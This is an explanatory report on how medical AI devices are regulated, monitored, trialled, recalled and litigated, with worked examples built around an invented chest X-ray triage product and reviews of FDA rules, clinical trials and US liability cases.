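- The description of modifications lists each change, how often the maker expects to make it, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
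- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and release it. It includes acceptance criteria, which are the results a new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others.

The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. A short plan for the X-ray software, with invented figures, might look like this.

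| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change A | Retrain the model on new films, at most twice a year, to catch more collapses on portable films |
| Change B | Accept films from new models of X-ray machine that meet a stated image quality |
| Data | Test films come from at least five hospitals that supplied no training films. Three radiologists label each film, with a CT scan where one exists |
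| Test | The maker runs the cleared version, the current version and the new version on the same films, which include 500 collapses, 200 of them on portable films |
| Acceptance limits | Sensitivity on portable films is significantly higher than the cleared version's. Overall sensitivity is at least 90%, with the lower end of its margin of error above 87%. Specificity is at least 95% |
| If a version fails | The maker records the failure and does not release the version |
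| Release | Hospitals get two weeks' notice and the new test results, and can return to the previous version |
| Impact assessment | Retraining could raise false alarms or weaken the model on fixed machines, so the maker reports both. It also tests changes A and B together |

Comparing each new version with the cleared one prevents the gradual decline that a chain of 510(k) clearances can allow. The maker should also replace some of the test films regularly, so that it does not choose versions that do well only on those films.

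If the maker then taught the model to spot misplaced feeding tubes, it would need a new application, even if the model spotted them as accurately as it finds collapsed lungs, because the plan doesn't mention feeding tubes. The FDA's 2024 guidance gives almost the same example in reverse, with feeding-tube software that learns to identify collapsed lungs. A version for children would also need a new application if the FDA had cleared the software only for adults.

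Even a listed change can require a new application if the maker departs from the protocol. If the maker could not find three radiologists and used the hospitals' original reports as labels instead, the reference standard would change, and meeting the acceptance limits would no longer show the same performance. Releasing a version that violates the plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

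The main weakness of these plans is that the maker tests the new version and decides whether it passes. The maker must keep the records but does not have to send the FDA the results before release. The plans work best when their limits are precise enough for an inspector to check later. They also partly address the hospital's question about who will tell it when the software changes, since the FDA recommends that makers disclose the plan in the labelling and explain how they will notify users.

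### When a supplier changes the model underneath

The symptom assistant may run on a foundation model that another company hosts. If that company updates the model, the assistant could give different advice even though its maker has changed nothing.

A change control plan works poorly here because the maker can't describe changes the supplier hasn't announced. The plan could set a test that any replacement model must pass, but the test protects patients only if the maker controls when the model is replaced. Lenz points out that under US quality rules, a design change after release triggers new verification, but generative AI may drift without a design change.

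Innolitics advises makers to negotiate notice of updates and "version pinning", which keeps a product on one version of the model. Pinning gives the maker time to test a replacement, though the supplier will probably retire the old version eventually. A maker that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has more control, but has to maintain the model itself.

Innolitics also proposed in 2024 that makers repeat a fixed test every night to catch unannounced changes. This should reveal a large change quickly, but a smaller one is harder to detect. If the rate of dangerous replies rose from one in 1,000 to one in 200, a maker running 200 cases a night would see at least one dangerous reply on 63% of nights after the change, but also on 18% of nights before it. The maker would need several nights' results to tell the difference, and patients would be using the changed model in the meantime.

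The FDA has not decided what makers must do. Its August 2026 discussion paper asked for views on contracts and technical controls that could detect a supplier's updates, Covington reports.

### Monitoring the X-ray software

The hospital sees ten collapsed lungs a month among about 500 emergency films. It can start by checking for input drift, which means comparing the new films with those in the maker's test. A computer can track patients' ages, image brightness and the share of films from portable machines without needing the diagnoses. A change is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the software has become less accurate, because the model may work just as well on films from a new scanner.

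The hospital can also track output drift, such as a change in how many films the software flags. This count is good for detecting extra false alarms but very poor for detecting missed collapses. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the software would flag about 34 films a month. If specificity fell to 90%, the number would rise to 58, which staff would soon notice. If sensitivity instead fell to 80%, the software would flag only one film fewer each month.

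To find missed collapses, someone has to compare the software's answers with a reference standard. Checking a random sample of unflagged films is slow, because a month's 466 or so unflagged films contain only one missed collapse if the software is working as claimed. A reviewer who read 100 of them each month would find the missed collapse about one month in five.

Radiologists already read every film at this hospital, so comparing all the software's flags with their reports takes little extra work. But radiologists may miss the same small collapses as the software, or read unflagged films less carefully. A panel that can't see the flags could therefore review the cases where the software and the radiologist disagree, plus a random sample of the rest.

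### How long a fall in sensitivity can go unseen

The hospital then needs an alarm threshold. Suppose it plots the number of missed collapses each month on a control chart, a graph with a limit that the count should rarely cross by chance. If there are ten collapses a month and the model has a sensitivity of 90%, the hospital expects one miss a month. It investigates any month with four or more misses, which would happen by chance about once in six and a half years.

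CT results, return visits and the panel's decisions take two months to arrive. The table shows how long the hospital would wait, on average, after a lasting fall in sensitivity.

| True sensitivity after the fall | Chance that a month's results raise the alarm | Average months of results needed | Average wait, including the two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 8.3 | About 10 months |
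| 70% | 35% | 2.9 | About 5 months |
| 60% | 62% | 1.6 | About 3½ months |

After a fall to 80%, the software would miss about 21 collapses before the alarm, roughly twice as many as it should. There is about a one in five chance that a full year of results would not raise the alarm, in which case the hospital would still be unaware of the problem 14 months after it began.

Lowering the limit to three misses would cut the average wait from ten months to about five, but would cause a false alarm roughly every 14 months. That may be acceptable for a condition that can kill. The hospital could also use a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small excesses from month to month and usually detects a small, lasting fall in performance sooner.

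Pooling results helps more. If ten such hospitals sent their figures to the maker, it would have 100 collapses a month. A limit of 18 misses would give a false alarm about once in eight years. It would detect a fall to 80% after 1.4 months of results on average, or about three and a half months with the delay. This works if a faulty update has affected all ten hospitals. If only one has bought an unsuitable scanner, its extra misses would go unnoticed in the total, so the maker should also check each hospital separately.

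Delays are much longer for some conditions. A cancer that software missed on a screening mammogram may not be found for a year or more.

### When a correct warning looks false

Monitoring is harder when a model predicts something that doctors can prevent. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. A model flags 100 patients, including 30 of those 50, so its sensitivity is 60% and 30% of its flags are correct.

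Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent 15 of the 30 cases. The records now show 35 cases of sepsis, of which the model flagged 15. Its measured sensitivity has dropped to 43%, and only 15% of its flags appear to be right. The model is as accurate as before, but a monitoring team that looked only at these figures might switch it off.

Retraining on such records can make a model much worse, because it learns that patients with those warning signs usually stay well. In 2023 Vaid and colleagues simulated this using intensive-care records. A model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining, with sensitivity held at 90%.

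A hospital can measure the model's accuracy before staff see any warnings, and afterwards record which warnings they acted on. Withholding warnings about a random group of patients would give a cleaner comparison, but would be hard to justify once there is good evidence that the warnings help. The X-ray software largely avoids the problem, because treating a collapsed lung does not remove it from an image already taken.

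### Adverse events and recalls

US device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that would likely cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report such a death to the FDA and the maker, and normally report serious injuries to the maker. Federal rules don't require hospitals to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

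These rules work better for a pump that stops than for software that gives a wrong answer. If the X-ray software misses a collapse and the patient dies after a long wait, staff may blame the queue or the radiologist, and they may not know what the software showed. Software with a sensitivity of 90% is expected to miss one collapse in ten, so a single miss does not prove that anything has gone wrong. A fall to 80% can be detected only across many patients, but the reporting system collects incidents one at a time.

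In 2025, Babic and colleagues examined the FDA's reports on about 950 AI devices and found that a handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports. They concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for assessing the devices' safety and effectiveness. A lack of reports about a model is therefore weak evidence that it is safe. The reporting duties do not apply to software that is not legally a device.

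In its 2024 guidance on change plans, the FDA partly recognises the gap by suggesting that makers explain how they will track misdiagnoses that don't qualify as adverse events. For generative AI, FDA advisers have suggested regular reviews of chat transcripts, error reports to the manufacturer and a central database of errors, according to RAPS. A central database could reveal patterns that no single hospital would see.

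When a maker finds a dangerous fault, it usually starts a recall itself. A software recall often means a patch, a warning to users or a return to an earlier version, rather than removal of the product. The FDA grades recalls by the danger to patients, with class I the most serious, whereas class I in its device categories is the lowest risk. A hospital that runs the software on its own server may keep using the faulty version until someone there installs the fix.

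### What hospitals do

Local validation means testing a model on a hospital's own patients before relying on it. The hospital could run the X-ray software on two years of stored films, which would include about 240 collapses, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about four points. Those films may come from machines the hospital has since replaced, so it would be sensible to then test the software on a few months of new films, with its flags hidden from staff. If the hospital keeps the stored films, it can also test each update on them during the maker's two weeks' notice.

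In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on responsible AI. It recommends that hospitals ask suppliers how they tested a tool, check that the tool works locally, monitor it according to risk and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital does not lose its accreditation for ignoring it.

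Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals and found that 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias. Federal figures for 2024 are higher, at about four in five for accuracy. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and the figures reveal little about how good the tests were, since a hospital that looked at 20 cases could give the same answer as one that looked at 2,000.

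It remains unclear how the maker and the hospital should divide the work of monitoring. The maker knows how the model works and can pool results from different hospitals, but the hospital has the diagnoses. A small hospital may have neither the staff to monitor a model nor enough patients to detect a fall in accuracy, so it depends on the maker or on other hospitals sharing their data.

### The FDA's request for evidence

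In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. The agency said that makers mostly test devices on stored data or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked about methods already in use at scale, including what triggers a closer investigation, how people combine automated checks with expert review, and what obstacles they face.

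Comments closed on 1 December 2025, and the FDA does not appear to have published a summary of them. 24x7 reported that the American Hospital Association saw gaps in the oversight of devices after deployment. The FDA asked about monitoring again in its August 2026 discussion paper, this time for generative AI.

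## Trials and recall records of authorised devices

A small hospital that cannot monitor its X-ray software may take FDA clearance as evidence that the software works. "Works" could mean that the software finds collapsed lungs as often as its maker claims, or that patients do better when the hospital uses it. Researchers have looked for evidence of both, mainly by searching for trials of authorised devices and counting devices that makers later recalled.

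### A census of 1,357 devices

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for registered trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, and found them for 34 devices (2.5%). Only three devices had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as survival, a stroke or the ability to live independently. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, three had a registered trial of any kind.

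Most of the 34 trials measured accuracy or a similar outcome. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials. Twenty-five trials enrolled 500 people or fewer, and nine reported results for subgroups.

The paper's title says that three devices were "actually tested on patient outcomes", but the search could have missed others. The researchers collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages, which date from the time of clearance, so a trial that began later would usually be missing. They looked only for ClinicalTrials.gov numbers and acknowledge that they did not search systematically for unregistered studies. The reviews of CE-marked radiology software, which did look for published studies, found some for a much larger share of products, although much of that evidence concerned accuracy.

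The census also has no comparison group of devices without AI, so it cannot show that makers test AI less thoroughly than other products. Some devices hardly need an outcome trial. If software measures a heart chamber as accurately as a technician but faster, a study of its accuracy may be enough.

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did not need FDA review because it counted as a reference tool under doctors' control rather than a device. The paper's claim that it spread abroad after FDA clearance therefore appears to be mistaken. In one Chinese study, Watson's recommendations matched doctors' decisions in only 12% of stomach cancer cases, but that result is not evidence about cleared devices.

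### What recall records measure

Makers recall products that break the laws the FDA enforces, and the fault may have nothing to do with AI. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined the causes makers gave for 162 recalls of AI devices. Makers attributed 42% to software design and 7% to manufacturing process control, and were still investigating 23%. "Software design" could include a program that crashes as well as a model that gives wrong answers.

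A recall also depends on somebody noticing the fault, which can take many months if a model merely becomes less accurate. A maker that monitors its products carefully may therefore recall more of them than a careless one.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recall events involving 60 devices, counting each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices.

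Lee and colleagues separately estimated a device's chance of an early recall, which that figure does not measure. Allowing for how long each device had been on sale, they put the chance at about 3.4% in the first year. Among devices not recalled in that year, the rate works out at about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. The early peak therefore does not seem to be just a result of most AI devices being new.

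Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too quickly. Another possible explanation is that these companies sell more scanners and other machines, which have more parts that can fail. The analysis adjusted for medical specialty and year of clearance, but not for whether a product included hardware.

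*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did adjust for hardware. The study followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, 43 of which had a recall. The last column of the table gives its estimate for a typical radiology product that includes hardware, with 95% intervals.

| Clinical study in public documents | Devices | Devices with a recall | Estimated chance of a recall within a year |
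|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2% to 12.7%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6% to 16.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6% to 19.2%) |

Before adjustment, devices without a study had three times the recall rate of devices with one. After adjustment, their estimated risk was about a third higher, and the intervals overlap almost completely.

The paper's headline finding is that devices with missing information had a hazard ratio of 1.39, meaning that at any given time their risk of a recall was an estimated 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true risk could be slightly lower or more than three times as high. Ren and colleagues call this an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

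Hardware had the strongest association with recall, with a hazard ratio of 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66). Recalls affected 12.1% of products that combined software with a device, but 2.1% of stand-alone software. This difference could account for the whole gap in the raw counts between devices without and with a clinical study. If clinical studies had no effect on recalls, and 57% of the devices without a study included hardware but only 5% of those with a study did, the recall rates would be 7.8% and 2.6%, as observed. These hardware shares are invented, and the real difference between them is probably smaller.

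Ren and colleagues may also have hidden a real effect by adjusting for faults that users and makers had reported. If poor testing lets faults through and those faults lead to recalls, the adjustment removes part of the effect of testing on recalls. Their statistical method also pulls uncertain estimates towards no effect. This is sensible with only 43 recalls and more than 30 variables, but it makes a modest effect harder to detect.

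Neither study can show that clinical testing prevents recalls, because makers decide which devices to test. A firm that pays for a clinical study may also write better code and answer complaints sooner.

Ren and colleagues also say that problems with how people used a device most often triggered recalls. In their data, 12 of the 43 recalled devices had such a problem on record, but the data don't show that it caused the recall. Makers blamed use error for only 2 of the 162 recalls that Chen and colleagues examined, despite having an obvious reason to blame users.

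### The MASAI trial

Randomised trials avoid this difficulty because chance decides who gets the AI. The largest completed trial of a device's effect on missed disease is MASAI, which tested AI in Swedish breast screening. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to screening with Transpara, a commercial product with FDA clearance and a CE mark. Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest score, and one radiologist read each of the rest.

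The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Some are cancers that the radiologists missed, and others grew quickly after the mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

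The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, and it succeeded, because the top of the confidence interval is below 1.20. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces "Fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers against 93, but a difference of 11 could easily be chance. AuntMinnie's headline, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, is wrong in another way, because interval cancers are by definition the ones that screening did not find.

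Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The gain in sensitivity depends on how the trial defined it, which was as the share of all known cancers that screening found. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Sensitivity with AI was therefore 6.4 out of 7.95 known cancers per 1,000 women. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78%, so most of the increase came from extra cancers found at screening.

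Randomisation should have made the two groups alike, so women in the other group probably had about as many of these extra cancers, still undiagnosed when follow-up ended. Finding them early may have saved some women from more serious treatment, but others may have had treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed them. The next rounds of screening should help show how many would have been found anyway, but learning whether fewer women die would take much longer.

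The reduction in workload is much clearer. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading, and screening was not measurably worse. The reduction matters in Sweden, where breast radiologists are scarce. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate. The same review describes a non-randomised study in South Korea, which also uses single reading, where detection was 13.8% higher with AI support.

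### Two trials that found no benefit

The LungIMPACT trial tested software that does much the same job as the invented X-ray product. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, studied qXR, a class IIb product with a CE mark, at five NHS trusts in England. Family doctors had requested the X-rays. On randomly chosen days, the software moved those it judged abnormal up the reading list to try to get lung cancer diagnosed sooner.

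Across 93,326 X-rays, the median wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34 with prioritisation. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without it. The 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer waited a median of 44 days for the diagnosis with prioritisation and 46 days without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Poor accuracy is unlikely to explain why using AI to prioritise abnormal chest X-rays did not speed up lung cancer diagnosis. Earlier tests had shown high sensitivity and specificity, according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, a study of staff and patients' experiences during the trial. Nick Woznitza, the principal investigator, said the bottleneck came after the X-ray report, when staff had to tell the patient and arrange the scan, the clinic and the specialists' meeting, according to UCLH BRC's *AI-driven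 prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*. In an earlier and much smaller study by members of the same team, radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

Radiologists in LungIMPACT could see the AI's findings on every X-ray, whether or not the software had reordered the list. The trial therefore tested prioritisation, not whether AI helps radiologists read X-rays better. It also doesn't show whether prioritisation helps patients with a collapsed lung, who could die from a 13-hour delay that makes little difference to someone who will wait weeks for a scan.

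The trial suggests that such software might raise many false alarms outside an emergency department. The software and the radiologist's report disagreed about at least one finding on about 28,000 X-rays. Among these, the software flagged 458 collapsed lungs, of which expert reviewers confirmed 11. The count excludes X-rays on which the software and the report fully agreed, so the overall share of correct flags may have been higher. But collapsed lungs are rare among patients sent for an X-ray by family doctors, so most flags would probably still be false alarms.

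A second British trial failed to show a benefit for a different reason. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomised 205 family doctors' practices, giving staff in 96 of them an AI stethoscope and training. The stethoscope's three algorithms, all with regulatory approval, check for signs of heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and valve disease. After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in these 96 practices was 0.94 times the rate in the others (0.86 to 1.02).

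The practices with the stethoscope had 701,933 patients but recorded only 12,725 examinations with it, or about 13 for each clinician who used it. With so few examinations, even a perfect device would have been unlikely to change the total number of detections much. Detection was higher where clinicians used it, and Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* says the technology worked well. That comparison is much weaker evidence than the randomised one, because clinicians probably chose the stethoscope for patients they already suspected of having heart disease.

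Most published trials of medical AI report better results with AI than without it. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials, excluding purely radiological ones, and classed 40 as positive and one as negative. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) found a significant benefit in 22 of 31 trials, mostly on intermediate measures such as the time needed to take an image. The reviewers judged only seven of the 31 trials to be at low risk of bias. When they pooled the trials of image-based decision support, major heart problems were 26% less common with AI, but they rated the certainty of their evidence as low or very low.

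A hospital cannot assume that an authorised device without a trial also has about a 70% chance of helping. Neither review was limited to authorised devices, successful trials are more likely to be published, and makers tend to run trials on products they expect to do well. Estimating how often authorised devices work would require testing a random sample of them.

### How long trials take, and which version they test

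MASAI randomised its first participants in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. A trial that counts deaths can be harder still. Suppose that 2% of patients with a collapsed lung die, and that the X-ray software would reduce this to 1.5%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 10,800 of these patients in each group. If each hospital saw ten cases a month, 60 hospitals would need three years to find enough patients for both groups. A trial that measured the time to treatment would need far fewer patients. But measuring too early a step can be misleading, as in LungIMPACT, where reports came 13 hours sooner and patients still waited as long for a diagnosis.

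The software can change while a trial is under way. Woznitza and colleagues kept qXR unchanged throughout their trial. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, and version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the main result appeared. Larsen, Lee and colleagues ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations from 2009 to 2018 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, 2026). The table shows how often each version gave the highest risk score, 10.

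| Share with a score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 25.2% | 31.4% |
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |

The newer version is better overall, but not for every patient. Of the 200 interval cancers, 23 rose to a score of 10 and 24 dropped below it. Under MASAI's rule, a score of 10 leads to a second reading, so about five more women in every 1,000 would get one with the newer version. Radiologists might also recall more healthy women, because more of the women they had recalled unnecessarily now score 10. A study of stored mammograms cannot show whether they would, because the radiologists who read those mammograms had no AI score.

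A hospital that buys Transpara today is therefore unlikely to get the version that MASAI tested. Repeating a five-year trial for every release would not help much, because each result would arrive after the next version was released. It is more practical to treat the trial as evidence for the software and reading rule in combination, and to compare each new version with the trial version on the same stored images. That is reasonable as long as radiologists keep using the scores in the same way. If a hospital wanted to leave low-scoring mammograms unread, it would need a new trial.

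## Liability for harm caused by AI

Trials and regulators don't cover every update to a model, but liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, gives the maker a reason to keep checking. Suppose a precaution for the X-ray software would cost $300,000 a year and prevent one death a year, for which a court would award the family $2 million. If every family sued and won, the maker would save money by taking the precaution. If only one in ten did, the maker would expect to pay $200,000 a year in damages, which is less than the precaution would cost.

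A guarantee from the maker might show the hospital how good the software is, which the threat of a lawsuit does not. Suppose the maker promised to pay $10,000 for every collapsed lung the software missed. The hospital sees 120 cases a year, so software with a sensitivity of 90% would miss about 12 and cost the maker about $120,000 a year, while software with a sensitivity of 60% would miss about 48 and cost it about $480,000. A maker that knew its software caught only 60% of cases would be unlikely to offer those terms, so the offer is some evidence that the software is better than that. The guarantee works only if someone finds the misses and the maker stays in business long enough to pay.

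### When lawsuits work better than inspectors

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives the standard economic account of when society should rely on lawsuits or safety rules. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm they cause, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. The table applies these factors to two kinds of AI.

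| Factor | X-ray software | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The maker knows its model best, though the FDA sees results from many similar products | The developer knows far more than any regulator, but cannot foresee every use |
| Ability to pay | A young company with one product might not survive a few death claims | The largest developers could pay for single deaths, but perhaps not for a disaster |
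| Chance of a lawsuit | Families may never learn that software was involved | Users often have a record of the chat, but victims of a cyberattack may not know which model helped |
| Running costs | Each case needs medical and software experts | Many harms are too small to be worth a lawsuit |

Liability is a better option than regulation when the maker knows more than the regulator, because the regulator may demand the wrong precautions. There is a stronger case for regulation when the maker could not pay for all the harm it might cause. A firm with $5 million that could cause $50 million of harm stands to lose only a tenth of the harm, so liability alone gives it too little reason to be careful.

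The main weakness of liability for the X-ray software is that a lawsuit is unlikely, because even a family that knows about the software cannot tell from a single missed collapsed lung that it is faulty. The case for regulating general-purpose models is strongest where one event could cause more damage than the developer could pay for.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) models the two together and finds that neither alone reduces risk by the right amount, and that combining them often works better. Regulation sets a minimum that applies even to firms with too little money to pay damages, and liability gives other firms a reason to take further precautions when they know of a danger the regulator has missed.

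### One missed diagnosis and four defendants

Suppose the maker has rebuilt its software on a foundation model that another company hosts. A man comes to the emergency department with chest pain. The software does not flag his chest X-ray, which waits four hours in the queue, and he dies of a collapsed lung before a radiologist reads it. In the United States, his family could consider suing four parties.

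| Defendant | What the family must prove | Where the claim tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctor | The doctor gave worse care than a competent colleague would have, and this caused the death | Experts disagree about whether the doctor should have looked at the film, or the man might have died anyway |
| Hospital | An employee was negligent, or the hospital chose, tested or monitored the software carelessly | The doctor may be an outside contractor, and hospitals have no settled standard for testing AI |
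| Device maker | The software was defective, lacked proper warnings or broke a promise, and this caused the miss | A sound version might have missed the same film, or the maker had warned the hospital's doctors |
| Foundation model supplier | The model itself was defective, or the supplier took a substantial part in designing the device | The fault may lie in how the device maker adapted the model |

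The family usually has to show that the mistake more likely than not caused the death. If 2% of patients die when treated promptly and 7% die after a four-hour wait, the wait accounts for five of seven deaths, or 71%, which is enough. If only 3% die after the wait, it accounts for one death in three, and the family would probably lose even if the doctor was plainly careless. In general, the delay has to more than double the risk. Some US states soften this rule by allowing partial damages for a lost chance of survival.

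A claim against a hospital may depend on what other hospitals do. The Joint Commission's guidance on testing AI locally is voluntary, but the plaintiff's lawyer could present it as evidence of what a reasonable hospital would have done. Some software suppliers' contracts also require the hospital to cover the supplier's legal costs if a patient sues.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to sue the maker. Suppose the brochure promises 90% and the true sensitivity is 80%. Of every 20 collapses the software misses, a version that kept the promise would still have missed about ten. The chance that the shortfall caused this particular miss is therefore 50%, just short of what the family needs. At a true sensitivity of 60%, the chance would be 75%. (This assumes that the better version catches everything the worse one does.)

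Software allows a test that few other products do. After a patient dies, an expert can run the patient's medical image through the version the maker tested and see whether it raises a flag. This works only if the maker has kept that version, and with a hosted model the supplier may already have retired it.

The supplier is the hardest of the four to sue. US law generally does not hold the seller of a sound general-purpose component responsible for a product that someone else designed badly. The supplier might also point to terms of use that forbid medical diagnosis.

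### What FDA review does to a lawsuit

A federal statute bars states from imposing requirements on medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A jury's verdict can amount to a requirement, so manufacturers argue that FDA review protects them from many lawsuits under state law, a defense called preemption.

The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that full premarket approval of a medical device bars state-law claims that its design was unsafe. The case concerned a balloon catheter that burst inside a patient's artery. The FDA had approved that specific design, and the maker could not make changes that affected safety without its permission. A jury that found the design unsafe would in effect have required a different one. Patients can still sue if the maker broke an FDA requirement and state law imposes a matching duty.

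In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), by contrast, the court allowed a patient's claims over a failed pacemaker lead to go ahead. The pacemaker had only a 510(k) clearance, for which the FDA had not required any particular design. The court noted that this review took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for a premarket approval.

Patients can generally bring ordinary state-law claims against the makers of listed AI devices, because nearly all of these devices were cleared through the 510(k) route. The X-ray company could argue that the special controls for triage software are specific enough to block some claims. Courts have accepted that argument for the warnings on tampon packets, whose content the FDA had prescribed in detail. But the triage controls set no minimum sensitivity, so a jury that found 80% sensitivity too low would not obviously contradict them.

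This statute gives no protection to software that is not legally a device, because the FDA has imposed no device requirements on such software. Lawsuits therefore matter most where nobody reviewed the product before sale.

In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that patients cannot sue a maker for deceiving the FDA, for example by hiding bad test results, because punishing such fraud is the agency's job.

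### Standards as evidence of care

US courts usually let a maker show in its defense that it followed a standard such as ISO 14971, which covers risk management for medical devices, but they do not treat this as conclusive. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Most tugs had no radio for weather reports either, but the court still found the owners at fault, because an entire industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

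Violating a binding safety rule usually affects liability much more than complying with one. In many states, a product that violates a safety regulation is defective for that reason alone, but one that complies may still be defective. Pennsylvania gives compliance even less weight in cases that depend on the product's design rather than the maker's conduct. In 2023 its Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's decision to keep evidence of industry standards from the jury in a case about a collapsed scaffold.

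The maker's own risk file can also help the family. In the invented risk entry for the X-ray software, the maker accepts one death per 100,000 patients. The family's lawyer could use this entry to show the jury that the maker foresaw this kind of death and decided in advance how many to accept. This possibility may tempt makers to write less down, although a maker with no risk file would look worse.

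### What courts and jurors have done so far

Few published decisions concern injuries from medical AI. In 2024 Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford University reported that a search of about 800 US tort cases involving AI and ordinary software found only 51 that concerned physical injuries. Lawyers therefore have to draw on decisions from other fields.

In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash that killed a young woman while the car's Autopilot was on. It assigned the other 67% to the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone. The verdict against Tesla came to about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The case is relevant to the maker of the X-ray software because the driver's carelessness did not free Tesla from paying. The plaintiffs also had to hire an expert to recover crash data that Tesla had said it could not find.

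Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including claims that the app's design was defective. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app was a defective product.

In another case, families accuse the health insurer UnitedHealth of using an algorithm to cut off nursing care that patients still needed. The company says the tool does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those based on the insurance contract to proceed.

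Authorities can also act before anyone is hurt. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised that its hospital software made severe errors less than once in 100,000 outputs. The attorney general's office thought this figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures.

In 2021 Tobia and colleagues studied how jurors might judge doctors who use AI. They gave about 2,000 US adults an invented case in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice and the patient was harmed. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting advice to give standard treatment than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended an unusual treatment, participants did not similarly favour doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment.

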